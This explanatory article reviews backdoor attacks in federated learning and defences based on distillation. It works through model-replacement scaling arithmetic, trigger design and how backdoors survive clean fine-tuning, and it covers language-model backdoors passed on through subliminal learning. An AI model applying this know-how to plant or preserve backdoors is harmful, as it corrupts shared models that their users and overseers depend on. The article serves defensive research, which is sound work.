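# Multi-teacher and mutual distillation as defences against backdoors in federated learning

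## What are backdoors in federated learning, and what is distillation?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weights to a central server, which merges the copies into a shared global model. Keeping the raw data with the clients protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore send weights that plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the global model.

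One family of proposed defences uses distillation, a training technique in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs or internal activations. In some of these defences, the server uses the client models as teachers for the global model. In others, two or more models train together and imitate each other.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), coined the term federated learning and supplied its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server draws a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current global weights $w_t$. Each client $k$ in the subset runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted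 average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

A client with 600 examples therefore counts twice as much as a client with 300. Security papers often weight clients equally instead. For instance, *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues, 2025) gives each of $N$ clients a weight of $1/N$.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks works, using pairs of digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random weights, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the same weights, $w_t$. McMahan and colleagues also mentioned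 clients that send corrupted updates, but considered them beyond the paper's scope.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The survey *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers. The attacker pastes a yellow square into the bottom-right corner of some training images of traffic signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". After training on the altered set, the classifier classifies clean signs correctly but labels any sign with the yellow square as a speed limit.

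A trigger can be a feature of the scene itself instead of an added patch. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues concentrated on these "semantic backdoors", as they call them, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). They made an image classifier label green cars as birds, and a word predictor finish a certain sentence with a word they chose. These backdoors are more worrying than the yellow square because nobody has to tamper with the input when the model is in use.

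Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a drop in clean accuracy would reveal the attack. A defender wants the attack success rate to fall while clean accuracy stays the same.

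The attack success rate can be above zero even when a backdoor attack fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a plain BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds, the attack's target class. A defence that lowers the rate to 10%, counted this way, has removed the backdoor entirely. If the testers exclude real birds from the count, a failed attack scores lower.

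### Poisoned data and manipulated weights

A malicious client can attack by poisoning only its data. It adds examples with the trigger and the target label to its training set, trains as the protocol prescribes, and sends the result. In the green-car experiments, 20 of the 64 images in each of the attacker's training batches had the backdoor feature. The rest were clean, so that the local model kept its accuracy on other inputs.

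The client can also manipulate the weights after training, since it does not have to send the model it trained. Alharbi and colleagues describe attackers who add a small perturbation to evade a detector, and attackers who scale up their weights to gain influence. Averaging in FedAvg dilutes the effect of poisoned data but gives almost no protection against scaling.

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, one of them malicious, and consider a single weight whose current global value is 0.50. The global model has nearly converged, so the nine honest clients all return roughly 0.50. The attacker's backdoored model has the value 0.80 in this position. If the attacker sends 0.80, the average is

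$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + 0.80}{10} = 0.53$$

and only a tenth of the intended change survives. If the attacker first multiplies its update (the difference of 0.30) by ten, it sends 0.50 + 3.00 = 3.50, and the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.50 + 3.50}{10} = 0.80$$

The same arithmetic holds for every weight in the network, so the new global model is the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this attack model replacement. The attacker multiplies the update, not the weights themselves. Submitting ten times 0.80 would push the average to 1.25, well past the target.

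The right factor depends on the server's settings. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, ten of 100 clients took part in each round and the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards their average, so the attacker needed a factor of 100. With unequal data, *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the factor as the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's number of examples. These factors also depend on the assumption that honest updates cancel out, but *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that they did not cancel during training, and its experiments tune the factor between 1 and the number of clients.

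Model replacement works even when it is imperfect. A single malicious client, selected in a single round, raised the global model's backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients kept training. Data poisoning alone failed in the same one-round setting. Over repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well with model replacement as an attacker controlling 20% did with data poisoning.

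Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than having malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had partly answered this objection. Deployed models keep learning after they converge, so the attacker gets many chances, and an attacker who doesn't know the right scaling factor can raise it each round and watch the result. The drawback is that the scaled update is enormous, and *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) counters it by clipping large updates. Clipping is one of the aggregation-based defences, which filter, reweight, clip or add noise to updates as the server combines them. Such filtering is harder under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol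 that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

### Unequal clients

Malicious updates are hard to spot because honest updates also differ from one another. Client data are usually non-IID, meaning that the data sets are not independent samples from one common distribution. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, each phone's update shifts the model towards its owner's pictures. Alharbi and colleagues point out that this variation can mask a malicious update, and a server that rejects every unusual update will also reject those from honest clients with unusual data.

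Most experimenters use the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over mixtures, to control how unevenly classes are spread across clients. They draw a random mix of classes for each client, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how uneven the mixes are. All clients have the same mix as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Hsu, Qi and Brown, in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), tested the full range on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients of 500 images each. At low $\alpha$, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% in one setting, against 86% for the same kind of network trained on pooled data.

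Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, which are 0.1 each on CIFAR-10, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\alpha$ unscaled for every class and describes 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten equally common classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance that two random images from one client share a class is 70% with scaling and 25% without it, compared with 10% when all clients have the same class mix. A claim of robustness at $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore means little without knowing which formula the experiments used.

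### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), gave distillation its usual form. A trained model, the teacher, labels inputs, and a second model, the student, learns to reproduce those labels. Each label gives a probability for every class, so the student learns from more than the teacher's top answer. A picture of a BMW has a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still much higher than its probability of being a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises.

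A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logits $z_i$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a sign classifier gives "stop" a logit of 6, "give way" 2 and "speed limit" 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, and the student would learn little beyond "stop". At $T = 4$ they are 0.60, 0.22 and 0.17, so the student can also learn how the wrong answers rank. Han, Huang and colleagues note in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) that too high a temperature does harm because training then puts too much weight on irrelevant classes.

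The usual measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}) = \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}}{p_i^{\text{student}}}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the student gives low probability to classes that the teacher rates highly. If true labels are available, training combines the two goals. Mora, Bellavista and colleagues, in *Knowledge Distillation for Federated Learning* (2022), write the total as

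$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{CE} + \lambda\, D_{KL}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the true labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Hinton and colleagues add that the softened term needs a factor of $T^2$, since its gradients otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.

The reference data are the inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher. They can be the original training set or a separate one, and they need no labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the small network to match the large one, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the reference data, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after a correction to one bias term. This is a concern for defenders because it shows that a student can pick up behaviour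 that the reference data never display, although a trigger may not resemble other inputs in the way that a 3 resembles other digits.

Multi-teacher distillation trains a student to imitate several teachers, most simply by training it on the average of their predicted probabilities. Hinton and colleagues did this with ten speech-recognition models. The ensemble raised accuracy on short frames of audio from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single student trained on its averaged outputs reached 60.8%.

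### Mutual learning

Distillation can also do without a finished teacher. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, in *Deep Mutual Learning* (2017), trained two networks together from scratch, each with its own loss:

$$L_1 = L_{C_1} + D_{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad L_2 = L_{C_2} + D_{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

$L_{C_1}$ and $L_{C_2}$ are the classification losses on the true labels, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions of the two networks. Each small batch of data is used to update the first network towards the labels and the second network's predictions, then to update the second network towards the labels and the first network's predictions. With $K$ networks, each network's loss averages the KL term over the other $K-1$ networks.

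On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the small network ResNet-32 scored 68.99% when it trained alone. Conventional distillation from a much larger pretrained network raised this to 69.48%. Mutual learning with the same larger network, untrained at the start, raised it to 70.73%. Mutual learning between two copies of ResNet-32 brought them to 71.19% and 70.75%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that two untrained networks can learn from each other without being misled because the labels guide both. The networks' different random starting weights lead them to different estimates of the next most likely classes, and each network learns from the other's estimates. This explanation depends on the labels being correct, which a malicious client's labels are not.

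### Attention maps

A student can imitate a teacher's inner layers as well as its outputs. In an image network, a layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each grid records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position in the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis, in *Paying More Attention to Attention* (2016), compress the stack into a single grid, the attention map. Several of their formulas do this, and the one in their main CIFAR-10 experiments squares the activations and sums them over the channels:

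$$F(A) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} |A_c|^2$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, with activations (1, 2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 3, 1). Summing the squared activations across channels gives the map (1 + 0, 4 + 1, 0 + 9, 1 + 1) = (1, 5, 9, 2). Without the squares, the map would be (1, 3, 3, 2), and the second and third positions would tie. Squaring favours the third position because one channel responds strongly there.

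Before comparing two maps, Zagoruyko and Komodakis divide each by its length so that the comparison depends on the pattern and not the overall strength. Here the length is $\sqrt{111} \approx 10.5$ and the normalised map is about (0.09, 0.47, 0.85, 0.19). The loss adds up the distances between the student's and the teacher's normalised maps at the chosen layers. The two networks can differ in width because each map sums over the channels. This appeals to defenders because, if a yellow square in the corner triggers a backdoor, the map may show strong activations in that corner, and training the student to imitate a clean teacher's map pushes it to lose them.

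### Where distillation enters a round

Researchers adopted distillation in federated learning mainly to solve problems other than security. Mora and colleagues list three: FedAvg requires every client to use the same network architecture, sending weights takes a lot of bandwidth, and averaging works poorly on non-IID data.

The server can distil after aggregation. In FedDF, a method that Mora and colleagues review, the server first averages the client models as usual, then fine-tunes the result to match the client models' averaged predictions on reference data. The server must therefore hold reference data and see each client's model separately. A malicious client's model also becomes one of the teachers, and Alharbi and colleagues warn that FedDF has no way to exclude it.

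Clients can distil during local training. Usually, the global model from the server is the teacher and the client's local model is the student. Distilling on the client's private data keeps the local model from drifting too far from the global one. *FMDL* (2023), a backdoor defence, instead has each client train a local model and a private model that teach each other, and uses attention maps to erase triggers. The server needs no reference data for client-side distillation, but it has to rely on clients to carry it out.

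Finally, in federated distillation, clients send their predictions on shared reference data instead of weights, and the server pools these predictions and returns them as targets for the next round. With 10,000 reference images and ten classes, a client sends 100,000 numbers per round, compared with 2.7 million weights for the network in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Distillation methods can also be combined. *Enabling Weak Client Participation via On-device Knowledge Distillation in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) lists one such combination, FedGEMS, in which clients exchange logits and distillation runs on both the clients and the server.

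## Why can distillation weaken a backdoor?

Distillation compares teacher and student only on the reference data. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the teacher's backdoor never activates during training, and the student gets no example of the backdoor behaviour to copy. Wu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that a backdoored teacher outputs the same logits as a clean model when the trigger is absent, so the backdoor cannot pass to the student.

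Replacing a backdoored teacher with a clean one would not change the student if two conditions hold. The reference data must contain neither the trigger nor anything the teacher mistakes for it, and the backdoor must not change the teacher's outputs on any other input. The loss would then be the same at every step with either teacher. However, an attacker can design a backdoor to violate these conditions.

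Even then, the argument covers only what the student learns during distillation. The student may already have the backdoor before distillation, as in FedDF, where it starts as the average of the client models, including malicious ones.

### New students

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different backdoor. They then used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images to distil each one into a smaller network that started without a backdoor. Attack success rates were 94% to 100% for the teachers and 0% to 17.8% for the students, with seven of the ten students below 5%. The students' accuracy on clean images was 69% to 79%, compared with more than 90% for the teachers. Some of the attacks counted as successful on the students may be ordinary mistakes.

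The result was very different when Hong and colleagues used patches of a single large image as reference data. Nobody had put a trigger in the patches, yet two of the backdoors reached the students with success rates of 99.6% and 100%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft labels can transfer a backdoor even when the reference data don't contain the trigger. They also suggest a simpler explanation for one of the two backdoors, whose trigger is a watermark that looks like random noise. Some of the altered patches may happen to resemble the watermark, in which case the reference data were not really free of triggers. Either way, a defender cannot assume that unusual reference data are safe just because nobody has tampered with them.

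### A student that starts with the backdoor

A linear model shows what happens when the student already has the backdoor. Suppose a sign classifier computes the score

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and answers "speed limit" if the score is positive and "stop" if it is negative. The ordinary feature $x_1$ is 1 for a speed-limit sign and −1 for a stop sign. The trigger feature $x_2$ is 1 if the sign has a yellow square on it and 0 otherwise. A malicious client has left the global model with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 5$. A clean stop sign scores −2, but a stop sign with a yellow square scores −2 + 5 = 3, so the model calls it a speed limit.

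The server now distils a teacher into this model. It converts each score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and minimises the KL divergence between teacher and student. The gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p^{\text{student}} - p^{\text{teacher}})\, x_j$$

On clean reference data, $x_2$ is always zero, so the gradient for $w_2$ is zero whatever the teacher predicts. Training can adjust $w_1$, but $w_2$ stays at 5. Even a perfectly clean teacher would not help, because its outputs on these data contain no information about what $w_2$ should be.

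Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces $w_2$ only slowly. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $w_2$ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.99995. After 1,000 steps, $w_2$ has shrunk by about 5%, from 5 to 4.76. If $w_1$ is still 2, the stop sign with the yellow square scores 2.76 and the backdoor still works. The backdoor fails only when $w_2$ drops below 2, which takes about 18,000 steps. Momentum, which lets steps in a consistent direction build up speed, would cut this to roughly 1,800 at its usual setting of 0.9.

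The same zero gradient keeps $w_2$ at zero in a new student that starts with $w_2 = 0$. The student can learn $w_1 = 2$ from the backdoored teacher and then classify the stop sign correctly with or without the yellow square. In this model, whether the student ends up with the backdoor depends only on its starting weights.

This seems to conflict with a theorem in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor, but the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. The clean loss in the example is flat in the direction of $w_2$, so it doesn't meet this assumption on its own. Weight decay adds a curvature of 0.0005, which is enough to meet the assumption but so small that the backdoor is removed very slowly.

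### Shared neurons

In a deep network, the trigger and the ordinary features pass through many of the same neurons, so training on clean data can change weights that the backdoor uses. Suppose the sign classifier has one hidden neuron, $h = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, and the score is $s = vh$ with $v = 1$. The trigger now adds $5v$ to the score. Clean data still give no gradient for the weight of 5, but they do give one for $v$, so distillation can weaken the backdoor by changing $v$.

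However, the loss does not favour that outcome. If $v$ falls to 0.9 while the 2 rises to 2.2, clean scores barely change, and the stop sign with the yellow square still scores −1.98 + 4.50 = 2.52.

Experiments on real networks also show that backdoors can survive clean training. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned networks with four different backdoors on all the clean data available to them. Only the BadNets backdoor stopped working. When they moved the weights along the line from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned model and beyond the fine-tuned model, attack success fell sharply with little loss on clean data.

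Their defence therefore pushes some of the weights as far as it can from their starting values while keeping the loss on clean data low. It reduced the success rate of the Blended attack, which mixes a trigger pattern into the image, from 99.92% to 0.22%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 96.11%. Sharing neurons can even make a backdoor harder to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that when the attacker poisons only a small part of the training data, backdoor and clean features become highly entangled, and plain fine-tuning fails completely.

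Comparing a student's outputs with its teacher's does not always reveal what the student has kept from its starting point. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied unwanted abilities in language models rather than backdoors. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then distilled the English-only model into two students, one starting from the bilingual model and one from random weights, until both matched its outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned both students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. If backdoors behave similarly, a malicious client that returns in a later round could quickly revive a backdoor that distillation had only suppressed.

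Starting from random weights requires a full training run. As a compromise, Lee and colleagues also tried shrinking the old weights and adding random noise before distilling. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

Sharing neurons can also pass a backdoor to a new student. Language-model researchers call it subliminal learning when a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated outputs. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher has a backdoor that makes it answer in French when the prompt contains a female name. A student built on the same base model learned to match the teacher's probabilities on sequences of numbers. It then answered in French on up to 17.0% of prompts with the female names used in the teacher's training, and on none with male names or no name. A student trained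 on only the numbers, without the probabilities, needed about 3.4 million examples before it produced any French on prompts with female names.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found no such leak for a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests. It explains this with the no-trigger argument that the backdoor does not change the teacher's outputs when the trigger is absent. The results may be compatible, since this experiment used generated sequences, which transferred the backdoor much less efficiently in *Beyond Owls*.

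*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory by Cloud and colleagues that applies when teacher and student start from the same weights, as clients in a FedAvg round do. Under suitable conditions, training on any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. The paper also reports that the effect can occur without a shared start, so starting the student from new random weights does not rule it out.

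*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) cites an experiment that found a related effect in small image classifiers. A student trained only on three extra logits, separate from the ten that classify handwritten digits, still recognised more than half of the test digits.

### Neural attention distillation

Because matching outputs has so little effect on the weights behind a trigger, some defences also match internal activations. An early example is neural attention distillation (NAD), by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*. They designed it to repair a single model from an untrusted source, not for federated learning. The defender has a small clean dataset, 5% of the training data in the main experiments, and fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on it. This copy is the teacher, and the original backdoored model is the student. The student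 trains on the same clean data with the loss

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{3} \left\| \frac{F(A_T^l)}{\|F(A_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{F(A_S^l)}{\|F(A_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here $F(A_T^l)$ and $F(A_S^l)$ are the teacher's and student's attention maps at three depths of the network, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to these maps.

Across six attacks, NAD reduced the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone, which is how NAD produces its teacher, left the attack success rate at 37.36%, so the student ended up with a much weaker backdoor than its teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention maps let the teacher's partial erasing effect accumulate in the student. If training continues too long, the student overfits to the partly cleaned teacher, so they recommend stopping after a few passes through the data.

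A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% has no backdoor to pass on, but it is a poor classifier. Against BadNets, its clean accuracy was only 61.21%. The student's attack success rate dropped to 4.55%, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 85.65% to 74.53%.

How well distillation removes a backdoor depends heavily on what the student is trained to match. Against BadNets, matching the raw activations channel by channel left an attack success rate of 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. Li and colleagues argue that the trigger's effect is spread over many channels and that the attention map combines it. They also say that backdoor neurons receive a gradient through the map even when clean images do not activate them. This can be true of channels that clean images activate weakly, but not of channels with zero activation, because the derivative of $|A_c|^2$ is $2A_c$, which is zero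 when $A_c$ is zero. In the linear example, where clean images never activate the trigger feature, an attention loss would therefore not remove the backdoor either.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticised NAD for leaving a non-negligible attack success rate and lowering accuracy, and proposed also matching the relations between attention maps. When Wei and colleagues retested NAD on a different network, it reduced the success rate of BadNets to 2.14% but left that of the Blended attack at 97.69%. Li and colleagues had reported 4.04% for an attack similar to Blended. Part of the gap may be because Li and colleagues chose a separate $\beta$ for each attack. A defender who does not know the attack cannot do this directly, so they suggest raising $\beta$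 until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

In federated learning, MultiKD and BadCleaner use several client models as teachers on the server, whereas *Fed-NAD* (Ma, Qi and colleagues) applies NAD on the clients. Each honest client trains a private teacher on its own clean data and uses it to purify the global model before further sharing. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report attack success rates 30% to 60% lower than with other defences. Each teacher's quality depends on how much clean data its client has.

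### Subtracting an attacker's updates

Wu and colleagues change the student's starting point directly. Their method, a form of federated unlearning, applies after a separate detector has identified the malicious client. The server keeps a running total of each client's past updates and subtracts the attacker's share from the global model:

$$w' = w_K - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta_t$$

$w_K$ is the global model after $K$ rounds, $N$ is the number of clients and $\Delta_t$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. In the linear example, honest clients never change $w_2$, so the subtraction restores its original value exactly. In a deep network, honest clients' later updates depend on changes the attacker made earlier. Subtraction removes those changes but keeps the updates that depend on them, and this mismatch damages the model.

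The server then repairs the damage by distillation on unlabelled reference data. The teacher is the old global model, which still contains the backdoor, and the student is the model after subtraction. Wu and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of them malicious. The table gives attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Data and network | Backdoored model | After subtraction | After distillation | Retrained without attacker | New student, random start |
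|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 96.2 / 84.1 | 0.0 / 32.9 | 2.2 / 84.8 | 3.8 / 84.3 | 1.7 / 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 86.9 / 78.8 | 0.0 / 37.3 | 4.4 / 79.4 | 4.9 / 77.8 | 14.7 / 68.4 |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 96.0 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 11.2 | 0.0 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 99.6 | 7.5 / 98.3 |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 100 / 92.4 | 5.6 / 91.6 | 7.5 / 92.9 | 8.9 / 92.4 | 12.3 / 88.1 |

The attack success rates of zero after subtraction are weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a model that misclassifies almost nine in ten traffic signs will seldom output the attacker's chosen label anyway. The rates after distillation are more informative. They rise slightly in three of the four rows but never exceed those of a model retrained without the attacker, so the backdoor does not return.

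The new students are weaker evidence for the no-trigger argument. The traffic-sign student has an attack success rate of 7.5% despite a clean accuracy of 98.3%. That rate is hard to explain by ordinary mistakes, and a small part of the backdoor may have passed from the teacher to the student.

Subtraction, rather than distillation, removes the backdoor here. When the honest clients continued training VGG16 after subtraction, without distillation, it reached an accuracy of 84.3% and an attack success rate of 0.6%. When they continued from the backdoored model without subtraction, the attack success rate stayed at 94.3%. Distillation is useful because it lets the server restore accuracy without labels or further work by clients. On MNIST, the student also stayed clean as long as fewer than 10% of the reference images carried the trigger.

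A backdoor can survive if the defence misses an attacker. Wu and colleagues had four malicious clients each plant one part of a larger trigger. The complete trigger still worked after they subtracted one client's updates and applied distillation. They had to subtract at least two clients' updates to disable it. In a second test, each of the four clients planted a separate backdoor with a different target class. Subtracting one client's updates left the other three backdoors intact, but the distillation that followed reduced them to a low level.

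The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) notes that the server must keep a history of updates and know which client sent each one. Wu and colleagues' method needs only the sum of each client's updates, but secure aggregation would hide even that. *Streamlined Federated Unlearning* (2024) criticises the approach for damaging the model first and then needing a separate step to repair it. *FedQUIT* (2024) avoids both stored updates and public reference data by distilling on the departing client's own data. This suits a client that asks the server to delete its contribution, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate.

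## How does a server use client models as several teachers?

A server that does not know who the attacker is cannot subtract the attacker's updates, but it can use every client model it receives in a round as a teacher, including any malicious ones. It averages the same models into a global model, which becomes the student, and trains it on a small clean dataset before the next round. The server has to run each client's model separately, so it cannot use secure aggregation.

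Two defences follow this plan, both with Jiale Zhang as first author. In *BadCleaner*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier defences for lowering accuracy and for needing large amounts of labelled clean data, which a federated server rarely has. Their server needs only a small amount of unlabelled clean data. It distils knowledge from several teachers into the global model and uses attention transfer to draw the model's attention away from trigger regions. They report that this reduces the success rates of state-of-the-art attacks without any loss of performance.

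Working without labels is a strict test of the idea because the server has to get its training signal from the teachers. A server with labels can fine-tune the global model on the correct answers, and this alone sometimes weakens a backdoor. The later method, MultiKD, uses labels, so it is harder to tell how much its teachers contribute.

### Attention maps for graphs

*MultiKD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies multi-teacher distillation to federated graph learning. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. The clients jointly train a graph neural network to classify whole graphs, for example by whether a compound is active against cancer. Each layer of the network computes a node's activations from the previous layer's activations for that node and its neighbours. The trigger is usually a small pattern of nodes and edges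 that the attacker inserts into a graph.

Each round starts with federated averaging that weights all clients equally. The server then feeds its clean graphs to the averaged model and to every client model from that round. For each layer, it computes an attention map as in neural attention distillation (NAD), but with one value per node instead of one per image position.

The server normalises the map $A^l$ of layer $l$ by subtracting its mean $\mu^l$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma^l$:

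$$\hat{A}^l = \frac{A^l - \mu^l}{\sigma^l + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For a molecule with four atoms and the map (1, 5, 9, 2), the mean is 4.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.11, so the normalised map is about (−1.04, 0.24, 1.53, −0.72), with the strongest activations at the third atom.

If a malicious client multiplies all the activations in a layer by ten, the normalised map stays the same, so scaling gives the attacker no extra influence over the maps that the student imitates. Scaling still increases the attacker's influence over the averaged weights that the student starts from.

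With $n$ teachers, the attention loss for layer $l$ is

$$L_{att}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| \hat{A}^l_S - \hat{A}^l_i \right\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{A}^l_S$ is the student's normalised map and $\hat{A}^l_i$ is that of teacher $i$. The total attention loss $L_{att}$ is a weighted sum over the layers.

Zhang and colleagues compare the student with each teacher separately to account for variation between teachers. Because the distances are squared, however, the result is the same as comparing the student with the average of the teachers' maps, plus a constant that has no effect on training. Suppose four honest teachers have the value 0.2 at some node and a malicious teacher has 1.7. If the student has the value $a$, the loss at this node is

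$$\frac{4(a-0.2)^2 + (a-1.7)^2}{5} = (a-0.5)^2 + 0.36$$

Training therefore moves the student towards 0.5, the average of the five values. The median would have been 0.2. MultiKD limits each malicious teacher to an equal share of the average but does not exclude any of them.

### Relations between layers

Zhang and colleagues worry that a small clean dataset is not enough for the student to learn the teachers' structure from attention maps alone. They therefore add a second loss, which compares how the layers of each model relate to one another. For every pair of layers $i$ and $j$ in a model, the server computes the cosine similarity of their normalised maps:

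$$R_{ij} = \frac{\hat{A}^i \cdot \hat{A}^j}{\|\hat{A}^i\|_2 \, \|\hat{A}^j\|_2}$$

Since the normalised maps have a mean of zero, this is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the two layers rank and space the nodes in the same way, and near 0 if their maps are unrelated. If the next layer of the example network has the map (2, 4, 6, 0), its correlation with (1, 5, 9, 2) is 0.90. The relation loss is the squared difference between the student's matrix and each teacher's, averaged over the teachers:

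$$L_{rel} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| R^S - R^T_i \right\|_2^2$$

Xia and colleagues' 2022 defence for single models already matched relations between layers. It measured the distance between two maps instead of their correlation, and it had to resize the maps first because the layers of an image network have grids of different sizes. MultiKD's maps all have one value per node, so the server can compare them directly.

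The relation matrix contains much less information than the maps. With three layers, it has only three distinct values for each graph, because the diagonal is always 1 and the two halves mirror each other. It also does not depend on which nodes have the strong activations. The correlations are equally high whether every layer of a model activates most strongly on the trigger's nodes or on a useful part of the molecule, so matching them cannot directly move a student's attention from one node to another.

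The remaining term, $L_{sup}$, is the ordinary classification loss on the true labels of the clean graphs. The server minimises

$$L = L_{sup} + \alpha L_{att} + \beta L_{rel}$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that MultiKD also distils the teachers' predictions, but this loss has no term for them. The teachers affect the student only through their attention maps and the relations between those maps. After ten passes through the clean data, the server sends the student to the clients as the new global model, and the process repeats in the next round.

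### Attack success before and after

The experiments had ten clients, and the server chose five at random in each round. Zhang and colleagues divided 80% of each dataset evenly among the clients for training. The server's clean data were 5% of the remaining test set, or 1% of the whole dataset, so each client had eight times as much data as the server.

PROTEINS and DD contain protein structures, and NCI1 and AIDS contain chemical compounds. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on each dataset:

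- Subgraph inserts a fixed pattern of nodes and edges.
- Motif chooses its pattern according to how often small structures occur in graphs.
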